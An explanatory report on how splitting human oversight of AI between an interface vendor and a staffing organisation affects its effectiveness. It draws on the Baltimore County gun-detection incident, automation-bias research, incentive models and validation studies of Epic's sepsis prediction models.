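# Human oversight of AI when one organisation builds the interface and another supplies the people

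## What does it mean to split human oversight between two organisations?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system, notice when its output is wrong or harmful, and intervene. Hospitals, employers, schools and social media companies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system need an interface, such as a screen with a stream of alerts, an explanation of the system's result and a button that cancels it. Often one organisation designs the interface and another employs the people. This arrangement is ordinary in commerce, but it means that no single organisation controls everything that affects the quality of the oversight.

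Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland entered into such an arrangement in 2023, when it bought a gun-detection system from Omnilert, a security company. The software searches images from the district's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms and estimates how likely a threat is. Alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff and then to the district, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other administrators receive the same alerts for information only.

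At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 the system issued an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School. A lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. By 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on the student, who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

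The overseers had caught the software's mistake within two minutes, but their decision did not reach someone who was acting on the original alert. Maryland's Inspector General for Education looked into why. The interface's design may have contributed. The Banner reported that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image, and that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text announcing a cancellation. On the staffing side, the inspector heard that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but nobody could produce attendance logs, and there had been no individual training. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed, while the district promised reminders and retraining. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* (2026)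 reported that students sued the district, the police department and the company together in November 2026.

### Who decides what

The *interface builder* is the organisation that designs the screens, alerts, explanations and override controls, in this case Omnilert. The *staffing organisation*, here the school district, selects, trains, schedules and manages the *overseers*, the people who do the checking. An *override* is an overseer's decision to reject or reverse what the system recommends, or to dismiss its alert. The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes the "provider" of a system from its "deployer". In the Maryland case the two roles partly overlap, because Omnilert also employs the people who do the first screening and is therefore the staffing organisation for that step.

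*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that can be used to judge how well the two organisations do the job together. The definition came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Oversight is *effective* to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe. The least demanding standard is that people take over when the system fails. A harder standard is that they detect its individual errors, and the hardest is that people and system together do better than either would alone.

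Under this definition, a person's presence alone does not count as effective oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise says that people who must approve every output provide no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. The definition also makes effectiveness a property of the whole arrangement, so neither a well-designed screen nor a well-trained workforce has a separate harm-reduction figure.

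Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues four conditions that an individual overseer must meet to be effective. Both organisations make decisions that bear on every one of them:

| What the overseer needs | What the interface builder decides | What the staffing organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the means to intervene | Which override controls exist and how many steps they take | Who has the authority to use them |
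| Epistemic access: enough knowledge to recognise a risk | What the display shows, how it explains a result, what the logs record | Whom to select and how to train them |
| Self-control: being in charge of one's own actions, and so not exhausted | The alert threshold, and with it the number of alerts | Workload and the length of shifts |
| Fitting intentions: the motivation to do the job properly | How much of the task calls for judgement | Targets, rewards and discipline |

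The columns overlap in practice. For instance, some vendors let customers adjust the threshold. Motivation also depends partly on the task that the interface presents, as well as on management. When Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests, many went through every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted, among other things, a clearer idea of their role and some insight into the AI's weaknesses.

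### Why organisations divide the work

The most obvious reason to split oversight is specialisation. A school district has hardly any machine learning engineers and little reason to hire them, while a software company has no radiologists on the ward. Faas and colleagues note that monitoring and intervention require expert judgement. The overseer is therefore typically someone who already knows the field, and such people mostly work for hospitals, schools and courts.

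Scale and cost also favour the split. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its technology, so they share the cost of development, and one correction can benefit every customer. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student, according to Matthews. Having people watch the cameras directly would be impractical. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so even if one person could follow fifty screens, the district would need 190 people on every shift.

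Adapting an AI tool to a hospital and validating it there also takes somebody who knows that hospital. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use it, and its performance varies from one hospital to the next, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In a statement quoted by the health reporter Anuja Vaidya, Epic said that it advises customers to validate and customise such models locally, and that its current sepsis model has built-in features for doing so.

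Gaube and colleagues go further and suggest that doing oversight well may often require spreading it across people and organisations. A developer who looks at aggregate data can see that a model has been slowly getting worse, which no single clinician could tell from their own patients. In another example, Omnilert's own screeners filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged before anyone at a school had to look. These are good reasons to split oversight, and most customers could not realistically build everything in-house.

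### Who buys from whom

Either organisation can be the other's customer. A hospital that buys a tool to give early warning of sepsis, or an employer that buys one to help rank job applicants, is a customer that uses its own employees to oversee the tool. In content moderation, where people check posts against a platform's rules, the interface builder can be the customer, as when a social media company builds the review screens itself and pays an outsourcing firm for the moderators' labour.

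When oversight is split, each organisation can repair only the part it controls. Suppose a hospital's nurses keep missing a badly placed warning. The hospital can retrain them, add staff or stop using the tool on its own, but moving the warning is up to the vendor. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected kinds of case and reports the problem to the vendor. A contract can give the customer more influence, and the consultancy Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* advises buyers to make error reporting a contractual obligation and to set a threshold that triggers a review by the vendor. Still, a vendor with hundreds of customers will weigh one hospital's request against all the others, and a hospital cannot easily threaten to leave a supplier whose software also holds its patient records.

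A social media company that outsources moderation is better placed to fix problems, because it can change its own screens and, as the paying client, press the contractor to change its training, staffing levels or targets. The contractor's moderators may be the first to discover that a button is in the wrong place, but their managers can only ask the client to move it, and may hesitate to ask when the contract is up for renewal. Buying a tool divides the power to fix problems between two organisations, whereas buying labour gives most of that power to the client and leaves much of the knowledge of what needs fixing with the contractor.

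### The arithmetic of alerts

A risk-scoring system gives each case a number and raises an alert when that number reaches the *alert threshold*, so the choice of threshold strongly affects the overseers' daily work. Suppose a system scores 1,000 cases, of which 30 are truly bad, and at its present threshold it flags 60% of the bad cases and 10% of the good ones. The overseers receive 115 alerts, of which 18 are correct (60% of 30) and 97 are false (10% of 970). The other 12 bad cases raise no alert. The share of alerts that are correct, called the system's *positive predictive value*, is 18 divided by 115, or about 16%. False alerts outnumber correct ones by more than five to one, even though the system handles nine in ten good cases correctly, because there are so many more good cases than bad ones.

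With a lower threshold, the system might flag 80% of the bad cases and 20% of the good ones. It would then raise 218 alerts, 24 of them correct, and the positive predictive value would drop to 11%. The system would catch six more bad cases, and the overseers would have 103 more alerts to read. If the interface builder sets the threshold, it also sets the workload of another organisation's employees.

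The mix of cases matters as much. If 300 of the 1,000 cases were bad instead of 30, the same system at the original threshold would raise 250 alerts, and 180 of them, or 72%, would be correct. A builder cannot say what share of its alerts will be correct without knowing the customer's mix of cases.

Low values occur in practice. An early version of Epic's sepsis model had a positive predictive value of 12% at one hospital system in 2018 and 2019, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so this figure does not establish the false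 positive rate above 99% that the students claim in their lawsuit. Nobody can calculate the percentage of correct alerts without first deciding what counts as one. An overseer also cannot tell from a score of 90% on the screen how often alerts with that score have proved right.

Overseers' performance needs its own measures. Their *detection rate* is the share of faulty outputs that they notice and correct, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that they wrongly reject. In the original example, the system produces 109 faulty outputs (97 false alerts and 12 missed bad cases) and 891 sound ones. An overseer who dismissed all 115 alerts unread would let all 30 bad cases through, yet have a detection rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The same overseer's false alarm rate is 100% if only the alerts are counted. Either rate therefore means little without a statement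 of which outputs it covers.

### Too much trust and too little attention

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so hiring experts helps but does not solve the problem. The AI was simulated, and the effect may differ in size in a real clinic. A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller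 effect. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). This may be partly because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, an order that the interface builder controls.

*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined almost 1.3 million reminders that records software sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

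*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* observes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision rather than a lapse. Ancker and colleagues could not check whether clinicians had responded correctly to the more than one million reminders in their study. They found that the number of reminders per visit, which depends on the software's rules, made a large difference to acceptance. They detected no effect from the number of patients or visits each clinician had in a year, both rough measures of workload. The number of visits depends on the employer's schedule.

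## Why does oversight fail when design and staffing are separate?

Too many alerts are only one reason overseers miss errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers, grouped under the technical design of the system, the individual overseer and the working environment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a similar division into users, technical design and organisations. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that, of the causes psychologists have found, a supplier can influence those that lie in the design of the system, its interface and its instructions. The customer controls workload, training and selection, and could even test people for susceptibility to bias before giving them the job.

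For most factors the division of control below follows from these works, and for the rest it follows from ordinary commercial practice.

| Factor | Effect on oversight | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to intervene | Without a working stop or override control, an overseer can only watch | Interface builder |
| Clarity of inputs, outputs and explanations | People must understand a result to judge it | Interface builder |
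| Reliability of the system | People pay less attention to a system that is usually right | Interface builder |
| Choice of outputs to review | Each case gets more attention, but nobody sees errors outside the selection | Mostly the interface builder |
| Training | Practice on the system's own errors makes them easier to spot | Staffing organisation, with examples that the builder holds |
| Expertise and conscientiousness | Experts recognise more errors, and careful people keep looking for them | Staffing organisation, through selection |
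| Conflicting duties | A manager who wants the best candidates may be slow to correct an unfair ranking | Staffing organisation |
| Accountability | Having to explain decisions can sharpen attention, but having to file a report after every override can discourage overrides | Staffing organisation |
| Adjustable speed and display | Overseers can slow the system down or call up more information | Both: the builder offers the settings, the employer lets people use them |
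| Order of judgement | Seeing the system's answer first pulls the overseer's own judgement towards it | Both: the builder sets the order on screen, the employer can require an independent view first |
| Exhaustion | Tired people lose concentration | Both: length of shifts and number of alerts |
| Motivation | Dull checking invites carelessness | Both: the task on the screen and the job around it |
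| Time pressure | A few seconds per warning leave no room to investigate | Both: how long an override stays possible and how many cases each person has |

Factors that are each controlled by one organisation can still combine to weaken oversight. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The vendor is responsible for the system's reliability, and the hospital is responsible for workload and shifts. A vendor that tests its product on rested volunteers will miss this combination, as will a hospital that reviews its rota without looking at the product.

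Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise conclude that automation bias results from interactions between personal, situational and technical characteristics. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that overseers avoid automation bias by checking the system's output. They argue that this requires output a person can verify, a person able and inclined to verify it, and circumstances that allow it. In their view, the weakest of the three limits how well overseers can check, so a better interface cannot make up for an impossible workload. The support for this claim is indirect, because the experiments they draw on mostly varied one factor at a time.

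The evidence on individual factors is also mixed. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a review that found reducing mental load was the most effective way to reduce automation bias. Yet *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found no effect from task complexity or interruptions. The list of factors is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much each factor matters.

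### How errors get through

When one organisation builds a tool and another staffs it, the builder may design for the wrong users. Suppose a vendor develops a scan-reading tool with senior radiologists, who want a technical explanation of each result so they can look for flaws. The hospital that buys the tool gives it to junior doctors on the night shift, who take the same explanation as a sign that the tool is reliable. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that very technical explanations, and even very simple ones, can strengthen misplaced trust. The risk was greatest among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Experience also helped readers resist wrong suggestions in the mammogram study, so a tool tested on senior radiologists would look much safer than it would be when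 junior doctors used it.

Overseers may also work in a way the designer did not expect. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some participants went through every test. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. An interface designed for people who pick out suspicious cases would not have suited them.

Alert volume causes trouble because the organisation that sets it does not have to respond to the alerts. The vendor has a reason to choose a low threshold, since a missed case of sepsis may damage its reputation, while a false alert takes up the time of another organisation's nurse. At five minutes each, the 103 additional alerts in the earlier example would take more than eight hours of nursing time.

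Alert fatigue can then cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. In *Deciding with the machine*, a ward nurse dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night by reflex. If nurses act on 90% of the 18 correct alerts at the original threshold, about 16 patients get help. The lower threshold produces 24 correct alerts, but if nurses act on only 60% of them, about 14 patients get help.

Overseers may also not know where the system is weak. Hondrich and Ruschemeier give the example of COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its more than 130 inputs did not include the severity of the crime, and judges did not know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects severity has no reason to consider it separately.

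A vendor's engineers often find such gaps during testing. That knowledge is useful only if it reaches the overseers, including those who join a year later. It has to pass through the vendor's support staff, then the customer's project team, then whoever runs the training, and it can get lost at any of these steps. Sterz and colleagues point to evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they meet some during training. The employer runs the training, but the vendor probably has the best collection of errors and may be reluctant to show customers its product's failures.

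Information can also fail to get from the people overseeing the AI back to its developers, who then miss patterns that only they could see. For example, a product might have a fault that occurs with one model of scanner, three times a month at each of 40 hospitals. The radiologists at each hospital correct their three cases and move on. The vendor could probably find the cause quickly if it received the records of all 120 corrections each month, but the fault will remain if those records stay in 40 separate hospital systems.

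The records sent back to the builder need to show why somebody clicked "dismiss", not only that they did. The builder has to provide a quick way to give a reason, and the employer has to allow time for it. The hospital may see little benefit in allowing that time, since most of the gain goes to the builder and its other customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem in checking AI systems generally, in which each deployer bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only a small part of the benefit.

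Updates can make good training obsolete. Suppose overseers have learnt that a document-processing tool misreads handwriting, so they read handwritten forms closely and skim typed ones. The vendor then releases a version that reads handwriting well but sometimes confuses the columns of typed tables. Until someone retrains them, the overseers will concentrate on the wrong documents. The vendor chooses the release date, and the employer may hear of the change only from a release note. Gaube and colleagues observe that the time from development to deployment is shrinking.

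An update that makes a system more accurate can still let more errors through if overseers come to trust the system and catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a system makes ten errors in every thousand cases and overseers catch seven, so three get through. If an update halves the errors to five but overseers then catch only one, four get through.

The two organisations can also rely on each other too much. A builder may accept a known error rate because a person will review the output. The staffing organisation may assign fewer or less experienced people because it has bought a tested product. Each decision would be reasonable if the other organisation's safeguard were as strong as assumed, but each weakens the safeguard the other organisation relies on. If a vendor expects overseers to catch eight errors in ten and they catch four, three times as many errors reach patients as the vendor calculated.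 Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that the law's current approach to human involvement lets manufacturers and deployers shirk responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Something similar can happen between individuals. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

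### Why neither side may pay for a remedy

An organisation may understand all this and still decide that improving its own part is not worth the money. In an example with invented figures, a vendor supplies a hospital with a system that produces 100 bad outputs a year, and each one the overseers miss costs 10. The vendor can invest in a better interface, and the hospital can invest in better training and staffing. Either investment costs 120 a year. The overseers catch 40 bad outputs if neither side invests, 50 if one does and 80 if both do. These figures assume that oversight is limited by its weakest link, since a good interface does little without trained people, and vice versa.

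| Who invests | Errors caught | Harm from missed errors | Cost of investing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| One side | 50 | 500 | 120 | 620 |
| Both sides | 80 | 200 | 240 | 440 |

If both organisations invest, they spend 240 to avoid harm of 400, a net gain of 160. If only one invests, it spends 120 to avoid harm of 100, a net loss of 20.

Suppose first that the hospital bears all the harm. The vendor gains nothing by investing, so it keeps its 120. The hospital expects this, and since investing alone would raise its cost from 600 to 620, it does not invest either. The overseers still miss 60 errors a year when they could miss 20.

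If the vendor and the hospital each bear half the harm, there are two stable outcomes, one where both invest and one where neither does. If neither invests, each loses 300, and a side that invested alone would lose 370 (250 in harm plus 120 for the investment). If both invest, each loses 220 (100 in harm plus 120 for the investment), and a side that stopped investing would lose 250. In both cases neither side can gain by changing course alone, and which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

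Joint investment is stable as long as the hospital bears between 40% and 60% of the harm. Once one side has invested, an investment by the other reduces the harm by a further 300, which is worth at least 120 to a side that bears 40% or more of it. But neither side investing is also stable, whatever the split, because a lone investment avoids only 100 even for a side that bears all the harm.

The results also depend on the weakest-link idea, and sharing the harm can make matters worse if that idea is wrong. If either investment alone raised the number of errors caught from 40 to 60, and both together raised it to 80, each would avoid harm of 200 regardless of what the other side did. A hospital that bore all the harm would then invest on its own. Under an equal split neither side would invest, because each would spend 120 to save itself 100.

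### Double moral hazard

Economists speak of *moral hazard* when someone takes too little care because others bear part of the consequences, and of *double moral hazard* when this applies to both parties to an arrangement and neither can fully observe the other's effort. Holmstrom (1982) analysed the problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border explains in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, that if only the team's joint output is observable, rewards can depend only on that output. Each member bears the full burden of working harder but receives only part of the gain, so each is tempted to free-ride. In the hospital example, an equal split can still work because each investment is all or nothing. If the two sides could invest in small steps, each would stop when half of the harm prevented by the next step no longer covered the cost of that step.

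Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who administers a scheme in which the members' rewards need not add up to what the team produces. For instance, the vendor and the hospital could each deposit 130 with an insurer and lose it in any year the overseers catch fewer than 80 errors. If the hospital invests, the vendor would then rather spend 120 than lose 130. This removes the temptation to free-ride, but a side that invested alone would still lose its deposit, and the scheme doesn't assure either side that the other will invest. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that Holmstrom's result does not generally hold for people who dislike risk. They might well object to losing a deposit because bad luck left the overseers a few errors short.

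Economists who study accident law deal with a related problem, called *bilateral precaution*, in which both parties' care affects the risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares two rules by the incentives they give to reduce accident losses. Strict liability makes people pay for any harm they cause, while negligence makes them pay only if they were careless. In the standard model, a negligence rule can lead both parties to take the right amount of care.

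In the hospital example, suppose the vendor pays for all the harm if it failed to invest, and the hospital bears the harm otherwise. The vendor must either spend 120 or pay at least 500, so it invests whatever the hospital does. The hospital then faces a cost of 320 if it invests and 500 if it doesn't, so it invests too. Joint investment is therefore the only stable outcome. The rule succeeds where a fixed split fails because it depends on what the vendor did and not just on how many errors got through. A court would therefore have to know what an adequate interface looks like and whether the vendor supplied one. Shavell's analysis also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run, which is optimistic for a dispute over where a warning was placed.

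*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party able to reduce harm will invest too little in doing so if it faces no legal liability. It says that the person who approves an AI agent's last step currently faces liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that developers should bear more liability as systems become more autonomous and developers know more about them than operators do, because operators can then do less to prevent harm. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favours joint liability for developer and deployer when a system keeps learning from its users, because the behaviour of both then affects the risk.

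### When contracts, reputation and repeat business help

The vendor and the hospital can gain 160 between them, so they have a reason to look for a deal, and some deals do not change who bears the harm. Under an equal split, one side only needs to invest first and let the other see it. Once the vendor has improved the interface, the hospital pays less if it invests too (220 instead of 250). The vendor can predict this, so it prefers to invest first and pay 220 rather than the 300 it would pay if neither side invested.

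If the hospital bears all the harm, it can offer the vendor a bonus for every year in which the overseers catch 80 errors. The bonus must exceed 120, or the vendor will not invest. It must also stay below 180, or the hospital would do better to skip its own investment, accept harm of 500 and avoid paying the bonus. A bonus of 150 meets both conditions. Liability clauses in hospital software contracts could also move part of the harm to the vendor. Either approach requires a detection rate that both sides accept as fair.

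The price of a product can give its provider some reason to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Next, the firms make their own safety investments and compete for customers. The provider has a reason to invest even if it suffers none of the harm, because a safer model is worth more to the firms. But it may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through the fee.

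In the hospital example, an investment by the vendor lowers the hospital's total cost from 600 to 320 (harm of 200 plus the hospital's own investment), a saving of 280. If the vendor can obtain half of this saving through a higher price, it receives 140 and invests. If it can obtain only 40%, it receives 112 and does not invest, even though investing would make the two sides better off in total. In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and finds much the same pattern, because the provider can pass the liability on through its fees. The model concerns safety training and relatively minor errors, so it supports the logic of the hospital example but not its numbers. Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Public hospitals and school districts may face little of this pressure.

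Selling to many customers also gives a vendor more reason to improve its interface. If an improvement costs 120 and serves ten similar hospitals, it costs 12 per hospital. A vendor that bears even an eighth of the harm will then invest whether or not the hospitals do, because its share of the 100 in harm avoided at each hospital is 12.5. Damage to its reputation could amount to that eighth if buyers can compare products by how many errors overseers catch with them. Without such figures, a vendor can blame poor results on a hospital's staff, and other buyers cannot tell whether it is right.

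No private arrangement will help if most of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose patients bear half of the cost of each missed error and cannot recover it. Joint investment then saves the vendor and the hospital only 200 together but still costs 240, so they would lose money on it even if they cooperated perfectly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the general point that deployers check too little whenever they bear only a fraction of the harm to society.

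When the harm does fall on the two organisations, a long relationship can take the place of a detailed contract. The hospital might pay the vendor an extra 200 at the start of each year to keep the interface up to standard, and stop paying if it finds that the vendor has not done so. With both sides investing, the hospital's total cost is 520, which is still less than 600. A vendor that skips the work saves 120 once but loses a profit of 80 in every later year, so the prospect of two more years of business is enough to make skipping it unprofitable. The threat to stop paying does not work in the last year of a contract. It also depends on the hospital noticing the problem, which is difficult because the hospital can count the errors its overseers caught but may learn of the others months later or never. If the number caught fell from 80 to 50, the hospital might conclude that the system had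 made fewer mistakes that year.

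## What has happened with decision support software in hospitals?

Decision support software reads a patient's record and gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations. A hospital that buys it supplies the people who oversee it and usually also configures part of the interface, for instance by setting the alert threshold and choosing who sees the alerts.

These local decisions seem to matter a great deal. Ratwani, Savage and Will (2018), in *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, had emergency physicians at four sites carry out standardised tasks in real record systems. Two sites used Epic and two used Cerner, yet the number of clicks, the time per task and the error rate varied widely. The experiment was a simulation, and differences between the physicians may explain some of the variation. Still, a hospital cannot assume that a product will be as safe on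 its wards as at another hospital.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but only 33% of those with sepsis (its *sensitivity*). The positive predictive value of 12% mentioned earlier comes from this study.

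Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic said each health system has to set its own thresholds for each type of user. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33%. Epic also noted that the model had flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Part of the dispute was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

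The Epic sepsis model did not do much better in later tests elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, using Epic's recommended threshold. The model flagged 15% of the sepsis cases within the six-hour window, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so its timing depended on the staff's routine as well as the software.

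### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model before they switched it on.

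The researchers used the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the model separates patients with and without sepsis. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The second version achieved between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site and on every measure.

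To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would flag 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The hospitals did not necessarily use these thresholds.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
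| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same model, one counting patients and the other counting alerts. The model flagged between four and eight patients for each one who developed sepsis, which a hospital might find acceptable. But it recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can exceed the threshold many times. If each high score counts as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

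To limit alert fatigue among nurses, a hospital can silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, where the second version was running without local tuning and without showing its scores to staff. When they simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They explain that an early false alert can suppress a later one that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

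### Why a threshold does not transfer

The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory because patients who went on to develop sepsis had lower scores at Michigan. The same score can indicate different levels of risk at different hospitals, and a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Each hospital had tuned its model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues also suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that starts in hospital, which is often more complicated. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

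A hospital that copies another's alert threshold can miss cases it would otherwise have caught. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten patients at a hospital develop sepsis, and that their highest scores beforehand are 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22, 28, 40 and 60. A threshold of 14 catches six of them. If the hospital switches to 37 because that threshold worked well elsewhere, it catches two. Its nurses will see fewer alerts and a larger share of them may be correct, so the change could look like an improvement to everyone on the ward. A hospital that copied a lower threshold would catch more cases but could give its staff many more false alerts.

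A vendor's default has the same problem. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, after which each health system chooses its own. A threshold of 25 flagged 62% of sepsis cases at the Boston hospitals. It would have flagged fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites in the table. Epic is therefore right that hospitals have to set their own thresholds, but a safe configuration then depends on each customer having the data and analysts to find one.

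### The missing blood counts

Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a patient's visit if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore discarded them. Patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the study excluded these patients, who made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases.

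The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining cases. At Michigan these were about 70% of the total, so the model would give a usable early warning in roughly 42% of all sepsis cases (60% of 70%). At Emory the equivalent figure is 54%. The builder had sound statistical reasons for the rule, but the share of cases it excludes depends on how quickly the hospital's staff draw blood and its laboratory returns the count. Clinicians need to know about this exclusion, or they may take the absence of an alert in the first hour as a sign that the patient is safe.

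Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how well clinicians responded to its alerts, and they did not design the study to show whether patients fared better. The model's warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, depending on the site. That is enough time to be useful if somebody acts on the warning. Staff could see the alerts during the study, which may have led them to order more tests and antibiotics. Because the definition of sepsis relied on such orders, this could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

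### How many hospitals check what they buy

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their software every year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the 2024 answers. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 78.2% had models from the company that supplied their record system. The survey asked whether these hospitals had used their own data to check models for accuracy, check them for bias and monitor them after they were in use. For most or all of their models, 65.6% had checked accuracy, 46.7% had done all three and 32.6% had done none.

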